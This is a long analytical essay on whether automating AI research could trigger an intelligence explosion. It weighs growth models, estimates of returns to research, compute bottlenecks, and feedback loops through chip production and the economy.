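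But AI could also gain abilities people have never had, such as putting what one mind has learned directly into another. Human history doesn't show how large a jump they would bring. The record since 2018 supports Christiano's view so far, since companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last and useful in its own right.

### Limits that come from biology

Some people on both sides think the dispute about prehistory matters less than it seems. They argue that human culture builds up slowly largely because people sleep, forget and die, and take so long to learn that each can master only a small part of what is known. AI need not share these biological limits, so it need not repeat our history, whichever side is right.

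Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made this point about a formal model of how human intelligence evolved. In the model, people need to learn from each other because their lives are short and their brain size is limited. A human needs disproportionately more resources to support a larger brain, while the resources needed for a larger AI grow roughly in line with its size. Shah still expects AI to learn from people in practice, because that lets it use what they already know.

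An experiment with 570 students, reported in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), supports part of this. The students played a computer game in which they combined materials into tools, then used those tools to make better ones. Some played four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others formed chains of four, in which each person played one session and inherited the previous player's recipes. The lone players scored much higher than the chains, and higher than groups who shared the same total time. By the fourth session, a lone player needed about 3 minutes to rebuild the earlier tools, while a newcomer needed almost 9.

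Derex and colleagues don't conclude that culture is unimportant. A hundred minutes is much shorter than a lifetime, and culture's great advantage is that it continues after people die. But in this game, one person with a long turn did better than a chain of four people with short turns, which gives some support to the view that a machine with a lasting memory would learn faster than a society does. Many of today's AI agents are more like the chain, because they begin each task with only the notes from earlier runs.

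The argument from biology covers how fast knowledge can spread and how long it lasts. It applies much less to finding new knowledge, because even a machine that runs around the clock has to wait for a crop to grow or a large model to finish training.

### What a language model inherits

A language model does not have to rebuild human culture, whatever made culture necessary for people. Evans and colleagues describe such models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's metaphor for how knowledge builds up without slipping back. A child takes twenty years to absorb a small part of what people have written, while training gives a model much more of it within months.

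But the written record leaves a lot out. The newcomers in Derex's chains had every successful recipe and were still slower than someone who had made the tools before. They lacked practice, and nobody had told them which combinations had failed. Scientific papers also rarely report failures, and they leave out much of the skill that people show each other at the bench and find hard to put into words. Older traditions that nobody wrote down are missing altogether. Vaesen and colleagues note that the Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge through song, dance and stories.

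In AI research, the knowledge missing from the written record includes which experiments are worth running and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Companies also keep many of their results secret. This holds back outsiders' models more than the companies' own, which could train on internal code, logs and discussions. AI agents leave written traces of most of what they do, so more of this knowledge may be written down as they take over more of the work.

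Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to treating inherited culture as a limit. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, he points out that humans built civilisation without outside teachers. Some minds must therefore be able to add to a tradition as well as absorb it. There is now evidence on whether AI can do this.

### Passing the tradition: mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code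 that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By its count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any one year of that period was four. It also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need only a long search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

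The whole mathematical profession had failed to solve these problems, often for decades, so a system trained on a tradition can go beyond it. This is stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because mathematics is far broader than Go and the model learned it from human work. It also counts against the idea that once a civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single system can get much further. The pace of results also matters for the argument with Christiano, because steady gains in ability can have sudden effects when many problems lie just beyond what people can do. Models improved step by step, but by djbinder's count the number of famous problems resolved went from at most four a year to 32 in six months.

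Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Almost all of its tradition is written down, and a mathematician needs no laboratory. A computer can often check a proof, which helps in training and also makes failed attempts easy to discard. A system that fails on ten problems for every one it advances is very useful if someone can pick out the successes, and much less useful if each failure takes up a month of experiments or looks just like a success. People had also already chosen the problems and stated them exactly.

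AI is likely to surpass human work first in the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making programs faster. It is harder to check whether a new training method will produce a more capable model, because no proof can settle that.

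## Whether AI research yields enough to speed itself up

A population of AI researchers could extend its own field without making progress accelerate. Each discovery makes the researchers more capable or more numerous, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, and several groups used it in 2025 and 2026 to estimate which is larger in AI research. Many of their estimates are close to the point where the effects cancel out.

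### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas. Applied to AI, it tracks the efficiency of software, A, which is how much work a given amount of computing yields. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, and L is the number of researchers. The model is:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are, λ is the duplication penalty, as before, and β (beta) is idea difficulty. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, because the team has already found the easier improvements.

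AI companies have so far made up for this by hiring more people. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, C. The number of researchers then depends on how efficiently the software runs, so L = CA, and the model becomes:

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Doubling efficiency now doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next improvements harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

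Ord uses r differently, for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in the usual sense and 1.2 in Ord's. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

The table shows how long it takes to reach a given efficiency if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Gain in efficiency | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
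| 32 times | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,024 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About a million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

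The model also has something to say about whether one human-level system could be enough. Suppose people and AI systems of equal ability work side by side, the number of people stays fixed, and AI does a share s of the work. A doubling of efficiency now multiplies only the AI part of the workforce, so growth accelerates only if:

s > 1/r

If r is 2, AI must do more than half of the work, and if r is 1.25, more than 80 per cent. One system in a field of ten thousand does about a ten-thousandth of the work, so r would have to be about 10,000, far above any published estimate. In this model, a single human-level system can't start an explosion by itself.

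The descendants of a single human-level AI might trigger an intelligence explosion if r is above 1, because better software increases the number of AI workers but not the number of human researchers. If we start with one system and keep the same chips, software efficiency would have to rise 10,000-fold before AI did half the work. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year. If we start with a thousand systems, it would take a little over three years.

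### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks, where each catch takes longer than the last. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

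Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up its pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

This evidence shows that β is above zero, which most people who take an explosion seriously already accept. An explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, and the chip industry may well have met that condition. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Chip progress still didn't explode,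 because doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. If AI could do research, improving it would also increase the capacity for further research.

Thorstad has a better argument about how long high returns would last. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and even slightly diminishing returns become severe over that many rounds of improvement. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so cleverer researchers would face it too. He gives little weight to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before others had made the easy discoveries.

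He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains on tests related to intelligence, including chess, Go and weather prediction. Ord shows that the chess evidence is weak because chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Progress can look linear or exponential depending on which of two reasonable scales someone chooses.

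Thorstad puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts sustained growth, which seems right for growth over many orders of magnitude. His objection is weaker against a smaller claim. If AI research accelerated until software was a hundred times as efficient and then slowed down, he would be right to doubt sustained growth, but one company could still run a hundred times as many AI workers on the same chips.

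### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if an AI system could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. They expect its developer could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump to a faster pace at once. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on r.

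Eth and Davidson estimate r from past growth rates. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Then r is 2, and a workforce that doubled whenever efficiency doubled would be more than enough to sustain that rate of progress. In several areas of computing, they found that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. They conclude that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that much more advanced systems could follow within months on the same hardware.

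Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists it with several other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied both vision and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
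| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant of these fields, so this result mildly supports the case for an explosion. But the method attributes all the improvement to research effort, although companies were also training much larger models every year.

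That matters because some improvements work only at large scale. In a 2025 study that Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain, approximately, was independent of model size. If the smaller figure were right, r would be about 0.1, given the recent growth in research staff. The smaller figure is probably too low for this purpose, because a company with a fixed stock of today's chips can already train large models and would keep the benefits it has gained from scale. But it might miss the next set of improvements if those need still larger models.

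Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company uses more computing for training. A software explosion would then stop almost as soon as it began, even if every historical estimate of r had been above 1.

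### How strong the loop is today

The value of r shows what would happen if AI did all the research. In the calibration they published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the response of research effort to AI capability
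- the response of AI capability to software efficiency

For the first, they assume software efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. For the last, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The index rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

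These two links determine how strong the remaining one must be. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which together must double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

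Cunningham and colleagues think the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6.

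The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. But an average over 16 points hides any rise across them. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

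The result also depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that it becomes ten times as efficient every year, counting every stage of building a model. With that figure and no other changes, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent would then exceed the threshold, so AI would already be in a self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. Because the answer changes when one uncertain input moves within its published range, the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling the question.

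### Naam's larger gap

Naam is much more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength, but in their own example the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

The same model can produce either number, depending on how one estimates the link from AI capability to research effort. One source is self-reported productivity, which varies between surveys. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those figures over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 4 to 7 times stronger.

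Another method starts from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the link is equal to:

γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ (gamma) measures how many extra copies an improvement in the model is worth. Existing estimates suggest that one extra point of capability is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If running AI researchers took a tenth of research spending, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. This matches Naam's range, though he may have reached it another way.

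The spending method assumes that a company divides its budget so that an extra pound would bring the same benefit wherever it was spent. If AI labour has recently become much better value and companies have not yet adjusted their budgets, its share of spending will understate its contribution. The share can also change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their total spending goes on AI labour, so the figure of a tenth is only an illustration.

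Naam has other reasons for doubt, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises. He argues that AI automates only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should bring less extra speed, and that there is no sign yet of faster progress. The last claim was soon in dispute, since METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at a longer period and found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of it took more resources, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Bloom's chips, that result alone can't show whether r is above or below 1.

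### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, and divides research into many tasks. Capability, α, is the share of those tasks that AI can perform, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work each chip produces on the AI's tasks.

If the tasks are complements, the human part sets a ceiling. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research output could be at most this many times its level without AI:

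(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

σ (sigma) measures how well plentiful work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, and he tests values from 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 6 times | 59 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 366 times | about 760,000 times |

When AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the others, which explains the twofold gain in the first column. The gains in the other columns are larger because AI does so much on its own tasks that it partly makes up for what people can't do. With σ at 0 and 90 per cent of the tasks automated, the gain is at most tenfold. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic when he notes that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm can make it at most ten times faster.

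A high ceiling on output is of little use without enough AI labour to approach it. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, but the company has only enough chips to run nine times as much AI labour as it has human labour. Its output is then at most ten times the human level, although the ceiling is 366 times. Automating more tasks would only spread the same AI labour more thinly.

An explosion therefore has two requirements. When cumulative research effort doubles, both the supply of AI labour and the human ceiling must at least double. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must be above 1:

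- Efficiency returns are about 1.07. He estimates that the work a chip can do on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold.
- Capability returns are about 3.45. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

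Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for each. An explosion followed in 49 per cent of the runs. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

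The capability figure rests on a weaker measure than the other figure, even though it looks safer. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and Tadepalli assumes that their length captures everything that makes research hard for AI. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of that kind, but could still be less intelligent than a person. It might lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data. If choosing a promising research direction is difficult for reasons unrelated to how long it takes, the share of research that AI can do may be growing much more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

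Tadepalli's model could underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, because it always leaves some tasks to people and counts superhuman judgement about what to study only as extra efficiency. He acknowledges that a different model would be needed if AI took over research completely. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and accounting for it would make an explosion harder.

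### Why the answers differ

These results are closer on the difficulty of research than their headline numbers suggest. Cunningham and colleagues assume returns of 1, and Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns is 1.07. The inputs are too uncertain for that difference to be meaningful. Both figures put AI research almost exactly at the point where a doubling of effort yields just enough progress to supply the next doubling.

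They differ mainly in whose work they count. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as it was when people still did much of the research, so their result is lower and should rise as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli asks where the process leads if automation continues at its recent pace, and his condition describes behaviour at very high levels of technology. Naam's number and the 9 per cent both describe the current loop. A weak loop in September 2026 therefore doesn't rule out an explosion later, and Tadepalli's simulations don't imply that one has begun.

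If r is close to 1, human-level AI would have to do nearly all the research before growth accelerated, because the required share in the simple model is 1/r. That share is 93 per cent with Tadepalli's figure of 1.07, but 53 per cent with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models. Getting from half the work to nearly all of it could take a long time if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

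### The time each cycle takes

All of these models treat improvement as continuous and so leave out the generation time. Ord includes it in a theorem that gives the exact conditions for infinite growth. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle of improvement, and Aₙ the level of ability after it. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if:

1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
2. Aₙ eventually passes every finite level

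The first condition requires the generation times to have a finite sum. Shrinking towards zero is not enough, because cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do that, yet their sum grows without limit. The second condition allows each cycle to add less than the one before, as long as the total gain grows without limit. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other.

Ord illustrates this with two imaginary processes. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of the starting time and multiplies ability A by 2^A, but ability never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth cycle is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 of the starting time, and adds only 1/n to ability, yet ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If both start at an ability of 1 and their first cycle takes a year, the first process reaches a number 620 digits long in just over two years. The second has only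 tripled by then, and takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether growth becomes infinite is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic it would be.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the program that surrounds a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the process and soon run out of improvements.

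Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could also shorten training runs. This could speed up progress considerably without removing the limit. In the accelerating example above, where λ − β is 0.2, the nineteenth doubling takes less than a month. A company that needed three months to train a model could keep up that pace only if each new model brought several doublings at once.

If there is a shortest possible cycle, and each cycle improves ability by a similar percentage, Ord expects an explosion to begin with exponential progress at human speed. Progress would then accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. He notes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of AI development into each year.

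In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit in a different way. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is 1.5, each small improvement leads to further improvements 1.5 times as large in the next cycle. Adding researchers can make the cycles more productive, but in his model the effect of an improvement can't grow by more than 1.5 times per cycle. The number can also fall below 1 as research becomes harder, ending the acceleration.

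AI could cross Burtsev's threshold while still below human level in many respects, or pass human level without crossing it. Companies could also cross it together when none would alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined number is 1.1, which is enough for AI research to accelerate.

### What a measurement can settle

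A common test for an explosion is whether each doubling of ability more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord warns that this test can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity. In a continuous model, the time to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for every step up from today's ability, and measurements cover only the steps already taken. Rising growth rates don't guarantee infinite growth either. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

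Thorstad similarly argues against believers that a single early success can't show that high returns will last. Ord's version applies to sceptics too, because low returns today don't prove that returns will stay low. Measured returns above 1 would still be good evidence that the next few doublings will come faster, whatever happens later. Ord suggests also tracking how the returns are changing and how short the cycles can become.

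Present estimates are too imprecise to settle even those nearer questions. Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval for efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model, with a duplication penalty of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take less than five years at the top of that range and about 130 years at the bottom.

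## Whether AI can outgrow its dependence on chips, energy and the wider economy

Better software lets each chip do more work, but other companies still have to make the chips, supply the power and put up the money. If AI research keeps needing more of these things, AI can improve only about as fast as the industries behind it can grow. If what it already has is enough, AI can keep improving without those industries growing, as long as they keep running.

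### What one training run draws on

To train a leading model, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips together for months. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, printing the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The chips also need a data centre and fast memory, which a few other firms supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The company must also gather training data, hire researchers and find investors to pay for all this before the model earns anything.

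Cunningham and colleagues have collected estimates of how fast these inputs grow. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still pay for most of the expansion.

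Much of AI's recent growth came from this extra hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the total work AI systems can do rises about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from more chips for running models, and the other factor of ten comes from models becoming cheaper to run. But models became cheaper to run partly because companies trained them with about 4.5 times as much computing each year, while better training algorithms contributed a factor of about three. If the stock of chips had stayed fixed, only that threefold gain would have remained, so hardware supplied about two-thirds of the doublings in AI work. Hardware's share falls to about half after including a further threefold gain that the essay attributes to improvements made after the main training.

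AI researchers might improve algorithms much faster than people have. But to keep up the 25-fold pace on fixed hardware, they would have to get about three times as many doublings a year from training algorithms as people did.

Hardware can keep growing for a while. Forethought's essay projected that training runs could grow to about 10,000 times their early-2025 size before power and other limits stopped them. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. Local opposition could stop this growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

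Most research computing is used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Cunningham and colleagues report that a March 2026 estimate found similar proportions at Chinese companies, and that another 2026 study found the same for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

The 90 per cent figure compares one use of computing with another and leaves out staff, so it does not measure how much research depends on experiments. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the right measure is the share of all research spending that goes on experiments, which the companies have not published. If that share were 60 per cent, for example, 1 per cent more computing for experiments would raise research effort by 0.6 per cent.

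### The compute bottleneck

If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers can grow very quickly while the number of chips stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on data and on computing for experiments as reasons software progress might then slow down. How much it would slow depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments.

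Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics:

F = [w K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing for experiments, L is research labour, and w is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same kind of measure Tadepalli used for tasks. Labour and computing are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

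Suppose the two have equal weight and both start at 1. Research labour then rises to 1,000 while computing stays at 1. The formula simplifies for two values of σ:

- If σ = 0.5, F = 2/(1/1 + 1/1,000), which is about 2.
- If σ = 2, F = [(√1 + √1,000)/2]², which is about 266.

The lower result follows the arithmetic that Thorstad applied to algorithms, since speeding up half of a process can at most double its speed.

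| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2, slightly more than the central estimate of 1.89 for language models. If σ is below 1, each improvement must make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

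These conditions describe the very long run. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.9, labour and computing are complements and research effort has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 512 times the original level. If σ is 0.5, an acceleration would end almost at once.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. If the price of computing halves relative to that of staff, a company that wants the most research for its money will multiply its computing per employee by 2^σ. If σ is 2, computing per employee quadruples and computing takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, computing per employee rises by only 41 per cent and its share of the budget falls.

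The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic model estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, at 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest AI models. As AI models grow, each such experiment takes more computing, so they divided research computing by training computing to get the number of large experiments a company could run. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

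The estimates conflict because the price of a calculation fell relative to wages over the period, while the price of a large experiment rose. In both models, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were probably using it to replace something else, but if it was getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the fraction would matter little, but a fraction that changed over time could distort both results. The second model is affected most, because the assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the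 model is meant to measure. The basic result is also insecure, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in a different way.

How much a shortage of chips slows AI research depends heavily on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand trials with the computing power needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this skill makes no difference as long as it stays constant. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, they would in effect get more experiments from the same chips, and the shortage would limit them less.

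Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Three feedback loops

Even if a shortage of chips stopped a software explosion, AI could help make more and better chips. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The times in the table are rough figures for today's industry.

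| Loop | What AI contributes | Time for one cycle | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms and training methods | Weeks to months | Nothing physical |
| Chip technology | Better chips from existing factories | Two or three years | Little, but companies must replace old chips |
| Chip production | More factories and more chips | Several years | Mining, construction, machine tools and power |

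AI could shorten these cycles by doing the design work faster. It would have less effect on physical steps, such as pouring concrete or taking a silicon wafer through the hundreds of stages that turn it into chips, which takes about three months in an advanced factory. The slower loops therefore have a longer minimum generation time than the software loop, but they supply the computing that it may run short of.

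The chip-production loop could start through ordinary commerce. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional who brings in $20 or even $200 an hour. At that rate of profit, investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips. Competition among a growing number of AIs would lower the price of the work and shrink the profit, but chip production could grow a lot before the profit disappeared.

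Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a general model of feedback loops in research and the wider economy. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they assumed full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

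The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it is little help in estimating how soon an explosion might come. But it shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a lot when software research is already near the threshold.

### How strong the economic loop is

Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition, in which progress sustains its own acceleration if three things add up to more than 1:

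- the software loop
- the loop in which AI income pays for larger training runs and more data
- the loop in which AI income pays for more computing for research

By their own figures, the software loop supplies a little under 0.6, so the other two loops would have to supply a little over 0.4. If all of that came from larger training runs, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise income by about 7 per cent. Income would have to nearly triple over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

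For one AI company, that is plausible, since revenues have been tripling every year. But better models account for only part of the increase, because customers were also finding new uses for existing models. One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but when the whole industry tries to buy more, it soon reaches the limit of what TSMC's factories can make.

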